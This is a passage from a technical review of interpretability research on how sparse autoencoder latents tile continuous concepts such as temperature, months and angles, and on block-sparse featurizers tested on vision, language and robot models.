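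Individual latents were still selective. For days of the week, different latents responded most strongly in the regions for different days. For years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. These latents may not all tile a continuous quantity, because the last digit of a written year is itself a category.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether Llama uses these shapes by moving its activations step by step between the average positions for neighbouring values. Its predictions changed smoothly, for example between "cold", "warm" and "hot". This shows that the positions affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the concept is a curve. A model's probabilities change smoothly along any path through activation space, and prompts that differ only in one number could easily trace a curve in any model.

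*The Geometric Wall* (2026) offers broader but less direct evidence. It fitted scaling curves to 844 SAEs from every layer of two Gemma models. Measures of the activations' geometry, such as dimension and curvature, predicted how quickly reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew. A layer's depth in the network did not reliably account for differences in that rate.

### Finding latents that belong together

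If many latents share a manifold, a researcher needs a way to identify which ones belong together. Similar direction is often a poor clue, because two latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and latents that cover distant parts of the same manifold may point in very different directions.

Bhalla and colleagues use firing patterns instead. They record each latent *i* as *s*ᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

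*p*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …) ∝ exp(*h*₁*s*₁ + *h*₂*s*₂ + … + *J*₁₂*s*₁*s*₂ + *J*₁₃*s*₁*s*₃ + …)

Each *h* accounts for how often a latent fires. Each *J* measures the direct link between two latents after allowing for all the others, and is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that capture a manifold have mostly positive links, latents that shatter it have mostly negative links, and dilution produces a mixture of both.

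Bhalla and colleagues compared measures on three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. This was a small test, with only nine latents chosen with the help of labels. But when the researchers applied the Ising method without labels to a whole SAE, it found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

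Bhalla and colleagues consider this a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct. Block-sparse methods instead build the groups into the dictionary.

### Tuning curves in brains

Brains often divide a continuous quantity among many cells in much the same way. Each cell covers part of the range, and these parts overlap. A cell's tuning curve shows how its response changes with the quantity. Examples of such cells are orientation-tuned cells in V1, place cells, and head-direction cells, which fire when an animal's head points a particular way.

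Suppose a head-direction cell fires steadily over a range of 60 degrees and is silent otherwise. If the animal faces all directions equally often, the cell is active a sixth of the time and has a lifetime index of about 0.83. A population of these cells with evenly spread preferred directions also has a population index of about 0.83 at every moment. Halving the range to 30 degrees would raise both indices to about 0.92, even though the head always has a direction in both cases.

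A broadly tuned cell can represent the same kind of quantity with a much lower lifetime index. The motor cortex neurons described earlier, whose firing rates follow a cosine of movement direction, have an index of at most about one third. For a quantity that is always present, the index therefore reflects the width of the tuning curves.

Bhalla and colleagues compare the responses of SAE latents with these tuning curves. The two are similar, and the latents that fire every ten years are a little like grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. But a head-direction cell is part of the brain and sends signals to other neurons, while a latent is part of a researcher's description of a network. In the angle example, the network stores only a cosine and a sine, and all 36 tiles come from the SAE. Tuning curves in an SAE are therefore not evidence that the network uses a population of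 narrowly tuned units.

### Naming, counting, steering and reproducing

An accurate label for one tile can still obscure the concept. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, written by the same researchers, describes one latent labelled as cold weather and its effects and another labelled as extreme heat. They lie at opposite ends of the temperature manifold, but neither label shows that a scale connects them. The usual interpretability test would not detect this because it scores each latent separately. Goodfire still considers SAEs useful as long as researchers remember that each latent gives only a partial view.

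Tiling also makes it hard to count concepts. In an SAE for the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the 77 latents' activation. If each latent were counted as one concept, there would be many more concepts than months.

Michaud and colleagues modeled how many of an SAE's latents common manifolds could take up. In their model, the *i*-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1 + *α*), and the loss on a manifold with *n* latents falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*β*. If *β* is smaller than *α*, the SAE lowers its loss more by adding latents to common manifolds than by learning rarer concepts. In one simulation with a single very common manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

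We don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. Michaud and colleagues suggest that *α* might be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how latents' firing frequencies decline in two Gemma SAEs. But the exponents they measured, 0.57 and 0.74, correspond to 1 + *α* in their formula, which would make *α* negative and rule out the problem. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to concept frequencies if tiling is common, because tiling makes latents fire less often.

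Very fine tiling seems rare in SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Neighbouring directions in the dictionary of 36 have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Michaud and colleagues found at most about 100 latents in the Gemma SAEs with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE they checked, those neighbours were all dead. This test would miss coarse tiling, since seven evenly spaced directions on a circle have neighbours with a similarity of only 0.62.

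Changing a single tile can also move an activation away from anything the network normally produces. At an angle of 0 degrees, the activation is (1, 0). Adding 2 units of the 90-degree direction gives (1, 2), which has an angle of 63 degrees and more than twice the normal length. Moving along the circle requires lowering some latents while raising others. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single latents is often unreliable.

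Tiling may also explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents. Rotating all 8 directions in the angle example by half a tile leaves the error unchanged. Each old direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its nearest new one, but their activations have a correlation of only about 0.43, because each latent fires on only half of the inputs that activate the other. How well two dictionaries seem to agree can therefore depend on whether we compare their directions or their activations.

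Bhalla and colleagues compared real SAEs and found that their directions agreed only weakly, and their activations on random text only slightly more. But the SAEs agreed strongly on how points were arranged along particular manifolds.

### What tiling preserves

An SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the shape of a manifold in its code and directions together. Peng and colleagues show that the code alone can preserve it. They gave a text embedding model all 366 dates of a leap year and kept only the activations of 12 latents related to months. Principal component analysis of those activations recovered a curved arrangement of dates like the one in the full embeddings. The same analysis of eight colour latents recovered an arrangement of 374 colours that also resembled the one in the full embeddings. Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours after exploring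 the data, so these results are illustrations more than tests.

The result also depends on how much the latents overlap. If each date activated only the latent for its own month, always at the same strength, all months would be equally far apart in the code, and January would be no closer to February than to July. With complete shattering, the code therefore loses the information about which values are close, though the latents' directions may still preserve it. Dilution keeps more of this information in the code because neighbouring values share latents.

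A circle may also come from ordinary on/off concepts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) used synthetic data with 12 binary features, one for each month, whose probabilities depended on a hidden position in the year. With the paper's default settings, and ignoring noise, each month's feature is present about 95% of the time at that point in the year, 62% of the time two months away, and almost never six months away. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder that compressed these features produced a similar circle. They consider the true dimension of such concepts an open question.

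Months and weekdays are weaker examples of continuous concepts than temperature or colour. There are only twelve month names, so twelve directions that tend to occur near one another might describe them completely. Temperature and colour have many values between the common words for them.

Peng and colleagues found agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which also suggests that many concepts do fit single directions. If the latents were tiles that narrowed as the dictionary grew, their firing would not correlate well across sizes. In the angle example, a latent that covers 45 degrees and one that covers 10 degrees within the same range have a correlation of only about 0.45.

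## Making groups of directions sparse instead of single directions

An SAE tiles a continuous quantity because it limits the number of active directions. Block sparsity instead limits the number of active groups of directions, called blocks, and lets the numbers inside an active block vary freely. An angle stored as cos *θ* and sin *θ* needs only one block with two directions. This block is active on every input, and its two numbers give the angle exactly.

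Assuming sparse blocks is weaker than the assumption behind SAEs, which are the special case of one direction per block. But it still requires that few blocks are active at once, and it doesn't make a dense quantity sparse. The block for the angle is active on every input, so it always counts toward the limit on active blocks, as a dense latent would in an SAE.

### From complex cells to blocks

The idea has a precedent in models of V1. Simple cells there respond to a striped pattern only if its light and dark stripes fall in the right places, while complex cells respond wherever the stripes fall. Adelson and Bergen's 1985 energy model explains the complex cells' response with two filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. If the pattern has contrast *A* and phase *φ*, the filters' outputs are *A* cos *φ* and *A* sin *φ*, so the sum of their squares is *A*² for every phase.

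In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer found that groups of this kind emerge from natural images. Their method, independent subspace analysis, takes the square root of the summed squared outputs of each group of filters and makes those group values sparse, but not the individual outputs within a group. The filters in a learned group had similar orientations and stripe widths but different phases. The match with real cells is imperfect. In *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, Hunter and Hibbard (2016) learned 200 pairs of filters from photographs taken from two viewpoints, like those of the two eyes. Only a minority of the pairs were good at detecting the differences between the two views that signal depth.

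A complex cell keeps the contrast and discards the phase. Interpretability researchers want to keep both kinds of information in a block's code. Its length shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows which version is present.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues write an activation vector as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*D*₁ + *z*₂*D*₂ + … + *z*_G *D*_G

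Each *D* is a block of *b* directions, and each *z* is a list of *b* numbers, one per direction. The best code minimises

½ (squared error) + *λ* × (number of active blocks)

This objective follows from a statistical model in which each block has a small, fixed chance of being active, an active block's code is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball, and the activation contains noise. The penalty *λ* depends on the ball's volume, which grows with the number of dimensions when the radius is large. A block with more dimensions must therefore reduce the error more for its activation to lower the objective.

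Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large dictionary, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- The Vanilla version computes *b* numbers for every block with a linear encoder. It keeps the *k* blocks whose codes are longest, sets the others to zero, and adds up the active blocks' contributions.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but the directions inside each block must be perpendicular and of unit length. It has no separate encoder. It projects the activation onto each block's own directions and multiplies the result by one learned scale.
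- The Group Lasso version shortens every code by a learned threshold. With a threshold of 2, the code (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.8, 2.4), and any code shorter than 2 becomes zero. A penalty on the sum of the lengths keeps most blocks inactive.

None of the three uses a ReLU, so the numbers can be negative. This lets a single direction represent both ends of an axis, which takes two latents in an ordinary SAE.

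### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested the featurizers on synthetic data with 128 known factors, half of them straight segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four factors. By my count, the factors have about 237 dimensions in total, but the space has only 128, so they have to share dimensions, unlike the 48 shapes that Bhalla and colleagues used.

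For each factor, Fel and colleagues found the block whose activity best predicted when the factor was present, and measured how much of the factor's variance that block recovered. The averages were 0.93 to 0.97 for the three featurizers and 0.53 for a TopK SAE, even though the SAE could use as many latents per factor as the factor had dimensions. A decoder given the true factors scored 0.99.

These data fit the block-sparse assumption perfectly, so the test shows that the method works if the assumption is true. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings. The Vanilla version did best with four active blocks, which matches the true number of active factors, but nobody knows that number for a real network.

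In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran an independent test on similar data and found a smaller advantage. Their Grassmannian featurizer recovered 0.77 of the variance on average. Single SAE latents recovered only 0.36, but grouping them after training by how they fired together raised this to between 0.60 and 0.65. When some factors tended to occur together, the Grassmannian featurizer's score stayed at 0.77, while the grouped SAE scores fell to between 0.41 and 0.59. Learning the groups during training therefore seems to help most when concepts are correlated, as they surely are in real data.

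Some factors still split between two blocks. The two blocks were usually nearly perpendicular, each covering part of the same shape. Increasing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't prevent the splitting, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every factor split. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by preventing blocks with overlapping directions from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered factors from 0.77 to 0.90.

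The researchers couldn't get a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks to work, because either the large blocks or the small ones were selected too often, depending on how block lengths were compared. When all the blocks were three-dimensional, up to three unrelated linear factors could end up in one block, so a block does not necessarily represent one concept.

### How much error a task can tolerate

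Real activations have no known factors to recover, so Fel and colleagues needed another way to decide when a reconstruction is good enough. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, to increasingly coarse steps and passed the results to linear readouts trained on the unrounded activations. Performance at classifying images and labelling their regions hardly dropped until the share of variance preserved, *R*², fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an *R*² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

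Coarse rounding sets small values to zero and roughly preserves large ones, so the result suggests that depth estimation relies more on weak components spread over many units, and that a sparse code that drops them will reduce performance more on continuous tasks. A reconstruction with an *R*² of 0.85 could be enough for recognising a rabbit but not for judging how far away it is. The DINOv2 dictionary with eight active latents per patch, at 88%, would fall between the two thresholds if both models tolerate error equally well.

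Depth was the only continuous task in this experiment, though, and rounding errors may differ from an SAE's errors. Readouts trained on the sparse codes themselves give some further support. They did better than readouts from the original activations on classification, but slightly worse on depth. They also did slightly worse on labelling regions, which is a categorical task, so the contrast may partly be between summarising an image and describing each part of it.

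### Counting the bits

Larger blocks always reduce the reconstruction error, so error alone can't determine the best block size. Fel and colleagues instead ask how many bits it takes to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. The total has four parts:

bits = log₂ C(*G*, *k*) + (numbers in the code) + (remaining error) + (share of the dictionary)

C(*G*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* active blocks out of *G*. Naming 5 of 1,000 blocks takes about 43 bits. If each block has three directions, this also identifies 15 directions. Naming 15 of 3,000 separate directions takes about 133 bits. Both codes also include 15 numbers, so the block code is about 90 bits shorter.

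The saving disappears if the directions in a block aren't needed together. Suppose an input contains 15 one-dimensional concepts that lie in 15 different blocks. Naming the blocks takes 109 bits, 24 fewer than naming the directions, but the block code must send 45 numbers instead of 15. The block code is shorter only if the 30 extra numbers take less than 0.8 bits each. A short description is therefore evidence that the directions vary together.

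On DINOv3, when the allowed error was 20% of the variance, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. But this comparison held the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed as the blocks grew, so a featurizer with three-dimensional blocks had three times as many directions as the SAE it was compared with. Both needed the same number of bits to name the active items, so the featurizer's advantage came from leaving less error.

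The best block size also depends on the design. For the Vanilla version it was between one and three, so an ordinary dictionary of single directions was sometimes best. Fel and colleagues note that the differences near the minimum were small, and they are more confident that blocks help in general than that any exact size is best.

### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block may not use all its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured how many are used by stable rank, usually defined as the total variance of a block's code divided by the variance along its strongest direction. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. They conclude that the model's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

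Effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, can be much larger than stable rank. Suppose a 16-dimensional block has a variance of 1 along its strongest direction and 0.133 along each of the other 15. Its stable rank is 3, although two thirds of the variance lies outside the strongest direction, and its effective rank is about 11.5. Fel and colleagues report an effective rank of about 10 out of 16 for the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions, but under 3 for the Group Lasso version. A stable rank near 3 therefore describes how much the strongest direction dominates, and doesn't mean that the other 13 dimensions are empty.

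The average stable rank also differs between models. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports about 5.3 for 16-dimensional blocks in a model that controls a robot arm.

Dalili and Mahdavi tried to learn each block's dimension by adding a penalty that shrinks directions the block hardly needs. On synthetic data, this lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks matched to eight-dimensional concepts stayed at 7.9. Even with the penalty, the effective rank for one-dimensional concepts was about four times the true dimension.

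### A single manifold for curves

InceptionV1, an older image model, has a well-known family of neurons that detect curves, each at a limited range of orientations. SAE latents trained on the model divide up the orientations in a similar way. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that responded to curves at every orientation. They then wrote its contribution as a function of the orientation *θ*:

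*m*(*θ*) = *m*₀ + (*a*₁ cos *θ* + *c*₁ sin *θ*) + (*a*₂ cos 2*θ* + *c*₂ sin 2*θ*) + …

Each pair of brackets is a Fourier mode. The first repeats every 360 degrees, the second every 180 and the third every 120. They accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total. Each mode generally fills two dimensions, so the three fill six, even though the curve's orientation is a single number. A block of two to four dimensions would be too small for this concept.

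To check that the higher modes were real, Fel and colleagues gave the same block a signal with only the first mode plus random noise. The second and third modes then held just 0.04% of the variance each, so noise doesn't explain the higher modes. But narrowly tuned neurons would also produce them. In a ring of neurons that each fire steadily over 60 degrees, like the head-direction cells in the earlier example, the first three modes hold 36%, 27% and 16% of the variance, compared with 44%, 26% and 17% for InceptionV1's response to curves.

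Fel and colleagues call the division into many SAE latents an artefact of the method rather than a property of the network. For curves this is only partly right, since the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations. The block shows that one variable can describe these neurons together, which is useful, but that doesn't mean the network lacks separate detectors.

Fel and colleagues also looked for representations of lighting in DINOv3, using computer-generated objects under a moving sun. The length of one block's code followed the brightness across 12 objects, and another block followed the amount of shadow. They found these blocks by searching for ones that varied with the lighting, so we should expect some agreement. The length of a code is also a single number, which one latent could in principle represent, so the brightness result is weaker evidence for blocks than the curves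 are.

### Choosing one region or adding several blocks

SMixAE, which Francel developed for language models, also treats concepts as having more than one dimension. It uses small groups of numbers but passes activations through a function similar to a ReLU. When Fel and colleagues allowed negative values and selected the active groups separately for each input, its score on their synthetic test rose from 0.71 to 0.85.

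A mixture of factor analysers divides activation space into regions. In the version of Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, each region has a centre *μ* and ten directions of variation *W*, and an activation in region *r* is

*x* ≈ *μ*ᵣ + *W*ᵣ*z*

The mixture method assumes that each activation comes from one region, whereas block sparsity adds several blocks together. To describe objects in ten colours and ten shapes, a mixture might need 100 regions, one for each combination, but a block-sparse dictionary could use one block for colour and one for shape. The mixture scored 0.38 on the synthetic test. The score rose to 0.88 when Fel and colleagues reused its learned directions but added several regions' contributions together.

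The low score is weak evidence about real networks, because the synthetic data were constructed as sums. The mixture would presumably score better on data where each point came from a single region. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues found that moving an activation towards a region's centre usually steered the model's output better than changing an SAE latent did. They also found that several neighbouring regions often covered one broad topic, such as emotions, so this method can also split a concept into several pieces.

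*Through the LENS* (2026) extends the mixture approach to models that process both images and text. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* also looks for multidimensional units without using labels. Its training objective is based on the distances between neighbouring activations. None of these experiments establishes which assumption best describes real networks.

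### Blocks in language and robot models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity suits images better than language or video. But Dalili and Mahdavi, who independently developed a similar method, found benefits in GPT-2. They compared 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active on each token, to SAEs with the same total number of directions and the same number of active directions.

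| Measure in GPT-2 | Block-sparse | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction quality after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption of first-letter concepts (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying a member of a concept family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption happens when the main latents for a concept stay inactive and other latents represent it instead. In the test of family members, the task is, for example, to identify which weekday a text mentions. This test is the fairest comparison for a multidimensional concept because every method could use at most six directions per family. The interpretability score may be lower because a whole block is hard to describe in one sentence.

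Robot models offer another test, since position and movement are continuous. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* redirected a robot towards a different object by changing how the model represented the object's name. In 60 trials with each method, the robot completed the task 93% of the time when the researchers changed an average of 2.3 blocks, and 75% when they changed 2.5 SAE latents. But each block had three directions, so they changed about seven directions when using blocks. When the researchers instead changed where the model saw the objects, about 20 blocks recovered 85% of the full effect, while 36 latents recovered 97%.

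Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP. They found blocks for colour, position and orientation, but most concepts were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. This is a milder form of the problem that led people to abandon single latents.

### Reporting a dense representation

Researchers who compare blocks with latents should report both the number of active units and the number of active directions. Twenty active blocks of six directions each are comparable to 20 latents by the first count and to 120 by the second. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with several block sizes, state which measure of rank they use, and report the spread across blocks, since an average rank near 3 could come from a mixture of one-dimensional and ten-dimensional concepts.

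As with latents, a report should include how often each block fires. For blocks that are active on nearly every input, the distribution of their codes is more informative than whether they are active. Researchers should describe this distribution using distances, lengths and ranks, because rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change them. Researchers who interpret a single axis, such as "the second number is brightness", need to give a reason for choosing that axis.

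Tests of reconstruction quality should include at least one continuous task if the representation might carry continuous quantities. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* also measures errors by their effect on the robot model's output. If *e* is the reconstruction error and *g* is the output's sensitivity to each activation, the score is the average of (*e* · *g*)². A small error in a sensitive direction can therefore raise the score more than a large error that has no effect on the output. Training with this score made the reconstructions less accurate overall but preserved the robot's predicted actions better.

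Because concepts can split between blocks, researchers should also retrain with different random starting points and check whether the same blocks reappear. Hindupur and colleagues argue that no single SAE design suits every kind of concept, so fitting a second method with a different assumption, such as a mixture of regions, would help show which structures depend on the choice of method.
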